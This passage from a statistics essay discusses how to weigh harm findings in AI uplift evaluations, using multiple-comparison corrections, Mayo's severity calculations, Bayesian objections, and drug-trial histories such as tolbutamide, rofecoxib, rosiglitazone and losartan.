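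Rothman's arithmetic is correct for a test chosen in advance, but not for the most extreme of many results, which is often the one a reader hears about. Schachtman (2014), in *Acknowledging Multiple Comparisons in Statistical Analysis*, on statistical evidence in court, argues that even on Rothman's view, nobody can reject a null hypothesis without considering the other comparisons, disclosed and undisclosed. Picking the most extreme result also inflates the estimate. If GPT-4 had no effect and OpenAI's 50 tests were independent, the largest difference would still average about 0.64 standard deviations. A correction for multiple tests sets a stricter threshold for significance but does not shrink that estimate.

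In safety evaluations, how bad a missed harm is relative to a false alarm matters more than the philosophy of correcting for multiple comparisons. OpenAI cautioned that missing a risk may be far worse than raising a false alarm, and that many standard methods aim mainly to prevent false positives. Suppose 5 of 50 tests concern real harms of 0.7 standard deviations and the other 45 don't. With 25 people per group, uncorrected tests find on average 4 of the real harms and give about 2.3 false alarms. With a Bonferroni correction, they find about 1.4 real harms and give almost no false alarms. Leaving the tests uncorrected is then better if missing a harm is at least 0.84 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one of the 50 harms is real, missing it would have to be about 4.6 times as bad.

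How much a false alarm matters depends on what is done in response. Rerunning a few hundred prompts is cheap, so a team can follow up several leads that come to nothing. A laboratory trial like Active Site's, which cost about $1.9 million, is harder to justify on a lead that may be false, and so is withholding a model from release. An uncorrected threshold is therefore easier to defend for deciding what to test again than for announcing that a model is dangerous.

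Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using lenient corrections in uplift studies and reporting both raw and corrected p-values, alongside effect sizes and confidence intervals. Readers can then decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters. They also recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect of concern. For an effect of 0.7 standard deviations, that would take about 45 people per group with one planned one-sided test, and about 92 per group with a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests.

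## Judge how severely the harm claim was tested and whether it is confirmed

Suppose a trial with 50 people in each arm ends with 15 successes in the AI arm and 5 in the internet-only arm. The one-sided p-value for this 20-point difference is about 0.006, which is evidence against the claim that AI makes no difference. But a decision about safeguards usually depends on a stronger claim, such as that AI access raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, and this p-value doesn't test that claim. The reader may also learn that the researchers measured 20 outcomes and reported this one because it stood out. Deborah Mayo's account of severe testing addresses both problems, although many Bayesian statisticians reject its treatment of selective reporting.

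### How to calculate severity

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, set two conditions for a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed with it less well. They compare this to a hard exam, where a high score is good evidence that a student has mastered the material because students who haven't would almost never score as high.

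After a significant result in a one-sided test, the severity of the claim that the true uplift δ exceeds some value δ₁ is

SEV(δ > δ₁) = P(D ≤ d; δ = δ₁)

Here d is the observed difference and D is the difference that a repeat of the trial would give. The calculation sets the true uplift at exactly δ₁ because, of all the values that would make the claim false, this one could most easily produce a difference as large as d. With the normal approximation, severity is Φ((d − δ₁)/SE), and the standard error in this trial is

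SE = √(0.30 × 0.70/50 + 0.10 × 0.90/50) = 0.0775

| Claim about the true uplift | Standard errors below the observed 20 points | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 points | 2.58 | 0.99 |
| Above 5 points | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| Above 10 points | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| Above 15 points | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Above 20 points | 0 | 0.50 |

If the true uplift were 10 points, about 90% of such trials would show a difference smaller than 20. The result is therefore good evidence that the uplift exceeds 5 points and fairly good evidence that it exceeds 10. It is poor evidence that the uplift exceeds 20, because if the true uplift were 20, half of such trials would show a larger difference than this one.

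The figures are approximate. The number of successes is always a whole number, so a repeat could give exactly the same difference. The severity of "above 10 points" is about 0.92 if such a repeat counts as agreeing less well with the claim, and about 0.87 if it doesn't. For "above 0 points", Fisher's exact test gives a severity of 0.989.

Severity describes how well a particular test, with a particular result, probed a particular claim, not the probability that the claim is true. Mayo and Spanos set no pass mark and suggest checking a few values. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, adds that a report should name at least one claim that the data do not warrant. A convenient choice is the claim that the true effect exceeds the observed difference, because its severity is always about 0.50.

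The claim "above 7.3 points" has a severity of 0.95, and 7.3 is also the lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval. Mayo and Spanos accept this correspondence but object that an interval doesn't distinguish between the values inside it. The two-sided 95% interval for this trial runs from about 5 to 35 points, so it contains both 6 and 34, but "above 6 points" has a severity of 0.96 and "above 34 points" has a severity of 0.04.

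### Severity uses the result and power uses the cut-off

Power depends on the cut-off for significance. In this design the cut-off is about 12 points, which gives 40% power against a 10-point uplift. Severity depends on the observed difference instead. If that difference had only just reached significance, the claim that the uplift is above 10 points would have had a severity of about 0.60, which is one minus the power. The observed difference was 20 points, so the severity is 0.90. Mayo and Spanos show that one minus the power is the lowest severity such a claim can have after a significant result.

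The sample size also affects what a given p-value supports. Suppose a trial with 500 people per arm ends with 77 successes against 50. Its one-sided p-value is almost the same as the smaller trial's, but the difference is only 5.4 points. The severity of "above 5 points" is 0.58, compared with 0.97 in the smaller trial, and the severity of "above 10 points" is about 0.01. Someone who saw only the two p-values could not tell that the larger trial had come close to ruling out a 10-point harm.

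After a null result, the interesting claims put a ceiling on the harm, and the formula turns round:

SEV(δ < δ₁) = P(D > d; δ = δ₁)

Two trials from earlier sections each had 50 people per arm and a non-significant result. One ended with 6 successes against 5, the other with 10 against 5.

| Claim about the true uplift | 6 against 5 | 10 against 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 points | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Below 10 points | 0.90 | 0.50 |
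| Below 15 points | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Below 20 points | 0.998 | 0.92 |

Both trials had the same power against a 10-point uplift, but the first provides fairly good evidence that the uplift is below 10 points, while the second provides almost none. Even the first falls short of the 0.95 that the non-inferiority test required.

Mayo and Spanos invent an analyst called Ms Rosy, who takes a non-significant result as evidence that any risk is absent or tiny. They check her claim by calculating how often a difference as small as the observed one would occur if the risk were larger than she says. In the trial with 10 successes against 5, Ms Rosy might report that AI adds less than 5 points. If it added exactly 5, about three-quarters of trials would show a smaller difference than this one, so her claim has a severity of only 0.24. The same data support the weaker claim that the uplift is probably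 not much above 20 points.

### When the result was the best of 20

Now suppose that the researchers measured 20 independent outcomes and reported the one with 15 successes against 5. If AI had no effect on any of them, the probability that a given outcome would show a difference smaller than 20 points is 0.9938. This uses the standard error that applies when both arms share a success rate of 20%, which is 0.08. The probability that all 20 would do so is

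0.9938²⁰ = 0.88

The severity of "some uplift" therefore drops from 0.99 to 0.88. A search like this one would find a difference of at least 20 points in about 12% of trials of a system that provides no uplift, the same figure a correction for 20 tests would give. With the other standard error, 0.0775, the severity is 0.91. Fisher's exact test gives 0.79, but it is stricter than necessary in a trial this small. If the outcomes are positively correlated, the true severity is between 0.88 and 0.99.

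If the 20 outcomes were independent, with no uplift and a 20% success rate in both arms, the largest difference between arms would average about 15 points by chance. The observed difference of 20 points is not much larger.

For larger claims, the effect of selection depends on AI's true effect on the unreported outcomes. Suppose the true uplift on this outcome was 10 points. If AI had no effect on the other 19, the probability that none of the 20 would show a difference of at least 20 points is about 0.80. If AI added 10 points on all of them, that probability falls to 0.13, because a moderate effect would have 20 chances to look large. The 0.90 from the first table therefore doesn't apply to an outcome picked in this way.

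Making many comparisons does not always lower severity by much. Mayo gives DNA matching as a case where searching through data is legitimate. If an unrelated person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a sample, searching a million profiles would produce a false match about once in a thousand searches. Such a search involves far more comparisons than the trial did, yet a match is still well tested. Mayo and Spanos therefore adjust error probabilities only when the search changes how well the test could detect the error in question.

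### From a difference to a danger

A severity of 0.97 applies only to a statistical claim about two success rates, not to the explanation of the difference or its relevance to a real attack. Using an example about blood lead, Mayo and Spanos note that a raised average would not by itself justify any particular account of the cause. They call inferring a favoured theory from a significant difference a fallacy of rejection. In an uplift trial, people in the AI arm might succeed more often because the novelty of the system kept them working longer. Testing whether the system supplied dangerous knowledge would require a comparison that could show it did not.

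*Form, Not Content* (İşcan, 2026) shows how such a comparison can work. The study tested whether small coding models repair failed programs better when the prompt contains information about their errors. It compared that prompt with a placebo that had the same structure but no useful information about the error. On 40 difficult cases, the models passed the public tests in 10 with the real information and in 12 with the placebo. İşcan had decided in advance that the informative prompt must beat an ordinary retry and then the placebo. Without the second comparison, any benefit from the prompt's layout would have counted as a benefit from its content. İşcan adds that these results are not evidence that the two prompts are equally good, which would need a separate test.

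### Does a post-hoc finding confirm anything?

Mayo and other error statisticians would say that the best-of-20 result does not confirm an uplift, at least until someone tests it again. Mayo describes a researcher who finds no overall benefit in a drug trial, then searches the unblinded data until some subgroup turns out to have done better on the drug. She compares this to the Texas marksman who draws a target around a cluster of bullet holes. The researcher chose the hypothesis to fit the data, so the two would have agreed whether or not the drug worked. On this view, the relevant probability is that of finding at least one impressive subgroup, because the test is meant to guard against mistaking chance for a real effect in any of them.

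Other statisticians accept the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence for competing hypotheses depends only on how probable each one makes the observed data. In the trial with 15 successes against 5, separate success rates of 30% and 10% make the result about 26 times as probable as a shared rate of 20% does. That ratio is the same whether the researchers planned one outcome or picked the best of 20. The philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz, whom Mayo quotes, acknowledged that the principle implies "the irrelevance of predesignation".

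The figure of 26 overstates the evidence for an uplift, because it compares "no uplift" with the value that fits best. A Bayes factor instead averages over the possible values. Suppose that the first hypothesis gives both arms the same success rate, with every value equally likely, and the second allows any two rates as long as the AI arm's is higher. The Bayes factor in favour of an uplift is then about 8.7, or 4.4 if the second hypothesis also allows the AI arm's rate to be lower. On the scale used in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022), both Bayes factors are moderate evidence and 26 would be strong.

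Bayesians and Mayo disagree partly over what "confirm" means. For Bayesians, data support a hypothesis if they raise its probability at all, so a post-hoc finding with a Bayes factor of 8.7 supports it to some degree. Mayo doesn't count data that agree with a hypothesis as evidence for it if the researchers could easily have obtained that agreement without an effect. On either view, the best-of-20 result is unconfirmed in the stricter sense, because it has not passed a confirmatory test.

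### How priors bring selection back in

Bayesians can still reach a cautious conclusion by starting with a low prior. If a reader gave uplift on the single planned outcome a prior probability of 50%, a Bayes factor of 8.7 raises it to 90%. If the outcome was one of 20 on which AI was unlikely to help, and the reader gave uplift on each a prior of 5%, the same factor raises the probability for that outcome to only 31%.

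Mayo objects that this "misidentifies what the problem really is". She argues that the search weakened the test but did not change how plausible the hypothesis was. She also cites the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, who saw no reason why knowledge of a quantity should depend on the experiment used to measure it. Her objection is a good one against lowering a prior because someone dredged the data, but it has less force against a reader who considered each of the 20 uplifts improbable all along.

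Selection can also enter through the likelihood, if the hypothesis is general enough. Compare the claim that AI has no effect on any outcome with the claim that it adds 20 points on exactly one of the 20, with no indication of which. The probability that the real one is the one reported is 1 in 20, and in that case the ratio is 26. Otherwise, the real uplift must be on an outcome that showed less than 20 points, which happens half the time. The overall ratio is about

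26/20 + (19/20) × 0.50 = 1.8

So the result is almost no evidence that AI helps with at least one outcome in the set. It is much better evidence about which outcome AI helps with, if it helps with one. This is close to Mayo's own reasoning about "some subgroup or other", and it uses only likelihoods. A Bayesian who knows that 19 outcomes went unreported has to do a calculation like this, but will overstate the evidence as badly as anyone else if not told about them.

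| Verdict on 15 successes against 5 | Single planned outcome | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of "some uplift" | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Likelihood ratio, 20 points against none on this outcome | 26 | 26 |
| Bayes factor for an uplift on this outcome | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Probability of an uplift on this outcome | 90%, from a prior of 50% | 31%, from a prior of 5% |

When the researchers planned a single outcome, the two accounts give similar numbers. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the uplift exceeds 10 points is 0.88, close to the severity of 0.90, and the probability that it exceeds 20 points is a little under one half. *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013) accepts that the two accounts can agree on numbers but denies that testers should read those numbers as degrees of belief.

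The accounts disagree when a reader had good reason to expect the particular uplift. Suppose earlier trials had already put the probability of help with this task at 50%. A Bayesian would keep the 90% however many other outcomes the researchers looked at, while the severity would still be 0.88. The Bayesian verdict is more sensible here, because the earlier trials are evidence and the 19 other outcomes don't cancel it. But readers are poor judges of what they would have expected before they saw a result, so a prior deserves this weight only if someone wrote it down beforehand or can derive it from published data.

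The same dispute arises when researchers keep collecting data until they get a significant result, which is tempting with agent runs because each one is cheap. If there is no real effect, a team that tests its data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will get a false positive about 14% of the time. With unlimited runs and repeated testing, it is certain to get one eventually. Mayo counts this higher error rate against the finding, whereas under the likelihood principle the stopping rule makes no difference to what the final data show.

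### Bayesian objections to severity

Van Dongen and colleagues agree with Mayo that severe testing matters but argue that her formula fails to capture it. In one of her examples, a leak in a water plant's cooling system discharges water into the ecosystem. The water should average 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. A sample of 100 measurements averages 152 with a standard error of 1, so the claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of 0.16, and Mayo concludes that the data are poor evidence of an emergency. Van Dongen and colleagues suppose instead that the normal temperature is 100. An average of 152 would then be alarming, but the severity of the same claim would still be 0.16. They conclude that severity doesn't take into account what is normal.

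Mayo replies that the normal value has not disappeared. A reading 52 standard errors above it would be overwhelming evidence that the temperature was not 100, and would make her suspect the instruments. But the reading would not show that the water was above 153, because a higher reading would have been more likely than not if the water averaged exactly 153. She adds that deciding what to do about a result is separate from deciding what it shows.

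Mayo is right about the evidence, but van Dongen and colleagues have identified a risk in using severity to make decisions. A plant manager should not wait for severe evidence of 153 degrees when the water is at about 152 and should be at 100. Similarly, a severity of 0.50 for the claim "above 20 points" does not make the trial reassuring if an uplift of 10 points would already be serious.

Their other objection is that Mayo's formula doesn't account for how specific a prediction is. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a correct forecast of rain on the third, fourth and seventh of next month is more impressive than a correct forecast of rain on any three days, because only one arrangement of wet and dry days fits the first forecast, while 4,060 fit the second. They also imagine a comparison of two trauma treatments, in which a precise hypothesis predicted each success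 rate to within a range of 10 percentage points and a vague one to within 50. When the results matched both, the precise hypothesis reached a Bayes factor of 4.37 with 8 patients in total, while the vague one reached only 3.89 with 40. However, support for a precise hypothesis drops quickly if the results fall outside its range.

This is useful for small safety evaluations. "AI access will help" is a vague prediction that many results would satisfy. If researchers had written beforehand that AI would raise success on one named step from about 10% to about 30%, and would not raise it on any other step, 15 successes against 5 on that step would be much more striking. However, specific hypotheses make it easy to forget the alternatives that nobody specified, as Mayo shows with van Dongen and colleagues' own example of swans. A single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black,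 so the rival hypothesis that 90% are white gets an infinite Bayes factor. But that swan does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that only 30% are white. The likelihood ratio of 26 has the same limitation, because it compares an uplift of 20 points only with no uplift. The data favour 20 points over 8 by a factor of only about 3.

*Tour I Power* discusses an example from the statistician Steven Goodman. He compared the null hypothesis of no effect with the effect that a test had 90% power to detect, and treated the two as equally likely beforehand. A result that only just reached significance made the larger effect about three times as likely as no effect, which gives it a probability of 75%. But if the effect were that large, 90% of results would be larger than the one observed, so the claim that the effect is at least that large has a severity of 0.10. The 75% is arithmetically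 correct, but it assumes that the true effect can't lie between the two values, which is rarely true of AI uplift.

Van Dongen and colleagues treat severity as a property of the experiment's design. They want tests that will probably yield strong evidence and will seldom mislead, but they concede that a test's severity doesn't affect the Bayes factor once the data are in. Mayo finds this inconsistent, because they say a claim has evidence in its favour only if the test had a low probability of misleading, yet their measure of evidence would be the same if that probability were high. She recommends that anyone who reports a Bayes factor also report how severely the data tested the claim, if only in words. Regulators already do something similar when they simulate the false-positive rate of some Bayesian drug trials. An AI evaluator could simulate the whole search across all 20 outcomes and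 report how often a harmless system would produce a Bayes factor of 8.7 or more on at least one of them.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have long debated whether a hypothesis gains more support from data it predicted than from data it was built to fit (called accommodation). If it mattered in itself whether the hypothesis came before the data, post-hoc findings would be weaker for that reason alone. Mayo and Cox (2006) list, among basic questions about statistical inference, whether it is relevant that looking at the data influenced the hypothesis.

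John Worrall says the difference depends on how the data were used. If a scientist uses a result to set a detail that a theory left open, the result supports that version of the theory over its other versions, but it does not support the general theory. Old data can fully support a hypothesis if they were not used to build it. In the best-of-20 case, the researchers used the data to choose the task and the size of the effect, so the data support "if AI helps with one of these tasks, it is this one" but not "AI helps". The likelihood ratio of 1.8 leads to nearly the same conclusion. If a threat assessment from the previous year had named this task, the result would support that assessment, even if the analysts had not read it before they looked at the data.

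In a 2004 paper on prediction and accommodation, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober connect the issue with overfitting, where a model fits the chance features of one dataset as well as its real pattern. Someone who builds a hypothesis to fit the data may overfit, and a successful prediction is a sign that they haven't. But this sign matters only when nobody can inspect how the hypothesis was built. If the method is visible and guards against overfitting, a hypothesis built to fit the data may deserve as much trust as one that predicted them.

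When a harm is found post hoc, it matters less when someone thought of the hypothesis than how many other hypotheses the analysts could have picked after seeing the data. Analysts who publish every outcome and shrink the extreme estimates towards the average give readers most of what a preregistration would have provided. Few reports do this. When they don't, timing is often the best available clue to how severely the claim was tested, and a harm found in an unplanned analysis should count for less than one found in a planned analysis.

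On every account, testing the hypothesis on new data settles the matter. A hypothesis suggested by the first trial becomes a prediction for the second, and if the second trial tests only that outcome, its severity needs no adjustment. İşcan's rule is that no effect seen during exploration counts as a finding until the researchers measure it again with new random seeds and newly generated answers. The comparison itself also needs checking. In İşcan's study, an earlier record had shown a 6-point gain from a method for allocating a model's attempts, but the gain disappeared when both sides had the same number of attempts, and İşcan withdrew the claim. Repeating the original comparison with new seeds might have reproduced the unfair advantage.

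### "Nobody was looking for it"

People sometimes argue that a finding of harm is more credible if it comes from a test designed for another purpose. Suppose a developer runs a trial to show that a safeguard reduces harmful behaviour, and finds that the agent becomes more harmful with it. The developer did not want this result, so it seems free of the bias a critic's study might have.

Selection can produce a finding of harm even when the team did not hope for one. The argument is right that researchers who hope for a result may choose flexible analyses, score borderline cases in its favour or stop collecting data at a convenient moment, and that a team hoping for the opposite has no reason to do so. But if the safeguard trial recorded 20 side outcomes and the team would have reported any that looked alarming, the probability that at least one would show a harm of 20 points by chance is still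 about 12%, so the severity is 0.88 whatever the team hoped to find.

A critic who wants to embarrass a developer can still remove the selection by registering one outcome in advance and using scorers who don't know which arm they are rating. With 15 successes against 5, that study would have a severity of 0.99. Karl Popper, from whom Mayo takes the idea of severe tests, asked for "serious attempts to refute the theory", as Mayo (2006) quotes him in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*. In her 2025 paper, she says that sincerely trying to find flaws is not enough, because what counts is whether the method was capable of finding them.

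By that standard, a test built for another purpose is often weaker. Its designers may not have defined the harm, trained anyone to score it or recorded mild cases. Not looking for the harm can also exaggerate the estimate of its size. If staff notice a harm only when the difference is at least 20 points, a true difference of 10 points will average about 23 in the trials where they notice it.

A better version of the argument concerns what reluctant researchers do after they find something. If a developer is equally reluctant to publish real harms and chance findings, its reluctance is no evidence that a published harm is real. But suppose it rechecks every alarming result and therefore publishes 80% of the real harms and only 20% of the chance findings. Publication then multiplies the odds that the harm is real by four. This evidence comes from the rechecking, so the report needs to include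 what the team repeated, on what data, and what else it would have reported, not just that the result was unexpected.

A claim of harm that researchers weren't looking for can still be well tested if they had few other results to choose from. In a safeguard trial with one planned outcome and one independent safety measure, an apparent harm could arise by chance in only two places. If the safety measure showed 15 harmful runs in 50 with the safeguard and 5 in 50 without it, the claim of "some harm" would have a severity of 0.99.

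## Compare the record of unplanned harm findings in drug trials

Researchers have been finding unplanned harms in drug trials for more than fifty years, and in some cases later trials tested whether the harm was real. Most drug trials resemble the safeguard tests described earlier. Their designers choose a sample size to measure a benefit, and a harm then appears in a different outcome. In uplift trials, the main outcome is itself the harm, but the sample size still isn't chosen for the secondary outcomes.

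### Why drug trials detect benefits more easily than harms

In *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, Stegenga (2016) distinguishes a trial's power to detect a benefit from its power to detect a harm. Suppose a trial with 1,000 patients per arm tests whether a drug cuts heart attacks from 20% to 15%. A two-sided 5% test has about 84% power to detect that reduction. If the drug also raises the rate of liver failure from 0.5% to 1%, the trial has only about 25% power to detect the increase. Stegenga cites Tsang, Colley and Lynd, who recalculated the power of trials that had reported no significant serious harms. Those trials' power to detect such harms ranged from 7% to 37%.

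Part of this gap is unavoidable because serious harms are often rare, but Stegenga argues that trial designers widen it. They exclude elderly patients and people who have other diseases or take other drugs. This makes the results less variable and a benefit easier to detect, but these are often the patients a drug is most likely to harm. Some designers give everyone the drug before the main trial and drop those who react badly. Many trials also end within weeks or months, too early to detect harms that take years to develop.

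Trial reports also leave out some of the evidence on harm. A review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007, cited in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, found that 27% gave no information on severe adverse events.

Stegenga's argument is a good reason to distrust a drug trial that reports no harm. It is weaker support for any particular harm finding, because an underpowered trial also overestimates the harms it detects.

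### Tolbutamide and the University Group Diabetes Program

In 1961 the University Group Diabetes Program (UGDP) began enrolling people with type 2 diabetes to test whether treatment prevented blood vessel complications. The treatments included a placebo, insulin in a standard or variable dose, and tolbutamide, then the most widely used diabetes pill. Curtis Meinert, deputy director of the coordinating centre, recalls in *The trials and tribulations of the University Group Diabetes Program* that the protocol mentioned death only in passing, because the investigators thought the trial was too small to show a difference in mortality.

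The University Group Diabetes Program trial produced an unplanned finding of harm from tolbutamide. *The University Group Diabetes Program* (Cornfield, 1971), a statistical defence of the findings, reports 26 cardiovascular deaths among 204 patients on tolbutamide and 10 among 205 on placebo. The difference is 7.9 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from 2.4 to 13.3 and a two-sided p-value of 0.005. In 1969 the investigators voted on whether to stop the drug. According to Meinert, the first count was 13 to 12 in favour of stopping, and an argument followed about who was entitled to vote.

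If the drug had truly doubled cardiovascular deaths from 5% to 10%, the trial would have had about 48% power, and its significant estimates would have averaged about 7 percentage points instead of the true 5. The observed difference of 7.9 points is therefore unsurprising even if the real harm was considerably smaller.

Critics objected that the investigators could not act on mortality because the protocol had not named it as an outcome. They also criticized the data, and several of those criticisms can be checked.

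The tolbutamide group had slightly more risk factors at the start. Cornfield used a model of each patient's baseline risk to calculate how many cardiovascular deaths to expect in each group if treatment had no effect. He got 10.7 for tolbutamide and 10.0 for placebo, so baseline differences explained less than one of the 16 excess deaths. The investigators had not recorded smoking history, but Cornfield calculated that even 20 percentage points more smokers on tolbutamide would add only 1.6 deaths. Random assignment would produce a gap that large about once in 50,000 trials.

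Kilo, Miller and Williamson (1980), in *The Achilles Heel of the University Group Diabetes Program*, pointed to an odd sex ratio among the placebo deaths. Cornfield's figures imply that 7 of 63 men on placebo died of cardiovascular causes, but only 3 of 142 women. If the low death rate among women was luck, tolbutamide would look more harmful than it was. But the two insulin groups together had 25 cardiovascular deaths among 414 patients, and comparing tolbutamide with them instead gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the finding of harm does not depend on the placebo group.

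**Causes of death.** There were 30 deaths from all causes on tolbutamide and 21 on placebo, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.17), so the case for harm depended on how doctors classified the deaths. Tattersall's history of the trial recounts James Moss's point that reassigning three deaths in each group would remove the significance. Moss was right, since the count would then be 23 against 13 (p = 0.08). But the reviewers who assigned the causes did not know which treatment each patient had received, so any mistakes should not have systematically favoured one group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) audited the death records in 1977 and found no major discrepancies.

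Critics also pointed out that cancer accounted for 7 of the 21 deaths on placebo and 2 of the 30 on tolbutamide (p = 0.023). They argued that, from this post-hoc comparison, one could as easily claim that tolbutamide prevents cancer. Cornfield replied that the comparison uses the wrong denominator, because extra heart deaths would lower cancer's share of all deaths even if the drug had no effect on cancer. Among all patients at risk, the difference in cancer deaths was not significant.

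The FDA's warning about cardiovascular deaths appeared on the label thirteen years after the agency first proposed it. It covers the whole sulfonylurea class of drugs, although the UGDP had tested only one of them.

Later evidence on sulfonylureas is mixed. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* cites a review of 115 randomised trials, in which the odds of death were 22% higher on these drugs (95% interval 1% to 49%), while major cardiovascular events seemed unaffected. The CAROLINA trial compared a newer sulfonylurea, glimepiride, with another diabetes drug, linagliptin. The *Portuguese-Brazilian evidence-based guideline on the management of hyperglycemia in type 2 diabetes* gives 362 cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or strokes among 3,010 patients on glimepiride and 356 among 3,023 on linagliptin. The trial's confidence interval rules out an increase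 of more than about 19% relative to linagliptin, far below the 2.6-fold rise in cardiovascular deaths in the UGDP. This is strong evidence against a large harm from glimepiride, but it cannot show whether tolbutamide killed patients in the 1960s.

### Rofecoxib, from VIGOR to APPROVe

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller that Merck designed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. The VIGOR trial, published in 2000, compared it with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. The planned outcome was ulcers, bleeding and other serious problems of the upper digestive tract. There were 56 cases on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen.

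Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 4 in the comparison group. The published report counted only 17 on rofecoxib because Merck had stopped counting cardiovascular events a month before it stopped counting digestive ones. Adding the three missing cases lowers the two-sided p-value from about 0.007 to 0.0015.

VIGOR had no placebo arm, so Merck could argue that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and rofecoxib had not caused any. To account for the whole difference in heart attacks between the two groups, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them, far more than aspirin does.

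The APPROVe trial settled the question by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo. It tested whether the drug prevented the return of bowel polyps in about 2,600 people, while an outside committee classified cardiovascular events under definitions set in advance. There were 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.9. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

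The relative risk in APPROVe was much lower than the fivefold difference in VIGOR. Exaggeration in VIGOR may not explain the whole drop, because APPROVe used half the dose, a different comparison group and a wider set of events. But VIGOR's estimate was based on only 24 heart attacks, so a later estimate was likely to be somewhat lower.

### Rosiglitazone and a disputed meta-analysis

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 2007. Most of the trials had been designed to study blood sugar, and few had enough heart attacks to analyse alone. In the pooled data, there were 86 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 72 in the comparison groups, which had fewer patients overall. The odds ratio for heart attack was 1.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. There were 39 cardiovascular deaths on rosiglitazone and 22 in the comparison groups, a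 difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

With a lower limit so close to 1, small changes in method mattered. Critics pointed out that the trials had not recorded heart attacks consistently and that the main analysis left out trials in which none occurred.

The manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, was already running a larger trial called RECORD, with cardiovascular death or hospitalisation as its main outcome. This outcome occurred in 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on older drugs. Stegenga calls it "gerrymandered" because it included many hospital stays that neither treatment was likely to have caused. The event counts support this criticism, since only 56 patients on the older drugs had a heart attack. If rosiglitazone had raised that number by 43%, the main outcome would have risen by only about 7%, well inside RECORD's confidence interval. Such dilution also makes a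 non-inferiority test easier to pass.

For heart attacks alone, RECORD found 64 against 56, with an interval for the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the meta-analysis's estimate of 1.43. Stegenga also notes that the trial's participants had heart attacks about 40% less often than comparable people with diabetes, which lowered its power further.

European regulators suspended the drug in 2010, and the FDA restricted it. An independent team then reclassified the events in RECORD and reached similar results, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions. Stegenga writes that rosiglitazone causes heart attacks, but these data don't establish that. They do clearly show a different harm, heart failure. RECORD had 61 cases on rosiglitazone and 29 on the older drugs.

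### Losartan and a benefit that disappeared

The ELITE trial had an unplanned finding of benefit, which a much larger trial then tested directly. ELITE compared losartan with an older drug, captopril, in 722 elderly people with heart failure. The planned outcome was kidney damage, which was equally common in both groups. But 17 of 352 patients on losartan died, compared with 32 of 370 on captopril (p = 0.035).

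With 49 deaths in all, losartan had to cut mortality by roughly 45% for the result to reach significance, and the observed reduction was about that size. Few drugs cut mortality that much compared with another effective treatment.

ELITE II made death the primary endpoint and enrolled 3,152 patients. This time 280 people died on losartan and 250 on captopril. The hazard ratio was 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.35, which ruled out a reduction in mortality of more than about 5% with losartan.

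### What distinguished the findings that held

| First finding | Events, drug against comparison | Two-sided p-value | What later data showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolbutamide (UGDP) | 26 against 10 cardiovascular deaths | 0.005 | Mixed results, mostly for related drugs |
| Rofecoxib (VIGOR) | 20 against 4 heart attacks | 0.0015 | Harm repeated against placebo |
| Rosiglitazone (42 trials pooled) | 86 against 72 heart attacks | 0.03 | Unresolved for heart attacks |
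| Losartan (ELITE) | 17 against 32 deaths | 0.035 | Benefit not repeated |

In these cases, the size of the difference compared with what chance would produce is a better guide to whether a finding held up than the number of events, though four cases are too few to establish a rule. Rofecoxib held up best even though it had the fewest events, and rosiglitazone, which had the most, remains disputed. The two findings with p-values just under 0.05 were the ones that failed or stayed unresolved, as one would expect of results picked from many outcomes.

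A plausible mechanism supported the finding of harm with rofecoxib. The drug suppresses a substance that inhibits clotting but not one that promotes it, and researchers had raised this concern before VIGOR appeared. Researchers proposed a mechanism for tolbutamide only after the finding. Sulfonylureas may block a process that protects heart muscle when its blood supply is cut, although *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* also describes an experiment that did not fit this explanation. Losartan's supporters had a mechanism too. Almost every drug that reaches a large trial has a biological rationale, and many of those drugs fail, so a mechanism is most convincing when someone wrote it down before the finding and it predicts that particular harm.

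None of the first findings came with a proper test of whether harm increased with dose. The UGDP used one fixed dose of tolbutamide, so the nearest substitute is to compare patients by how consistently they took it. Cornfield reports 22 cardiovascular deaths among the 151 patients who took nearly all their tolbutamide and 5 among the 143 who took nearly all their placebo, a fourfold difference, compared with 2.6-fold among all patients. A real harm would produce this pattern, but Cornfield warned that the comparison is unreliable because patients who follow instructions differ from those who don't.

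A consistent definition of the outcome protects against biased counting but not against chance. Nobody disputed who had died in ELITE, yet its mortality finding failed to replicate. Inconsistent definitions prolonged the arguments over VIGOR and rosiglitazone because critics could question which events to count.

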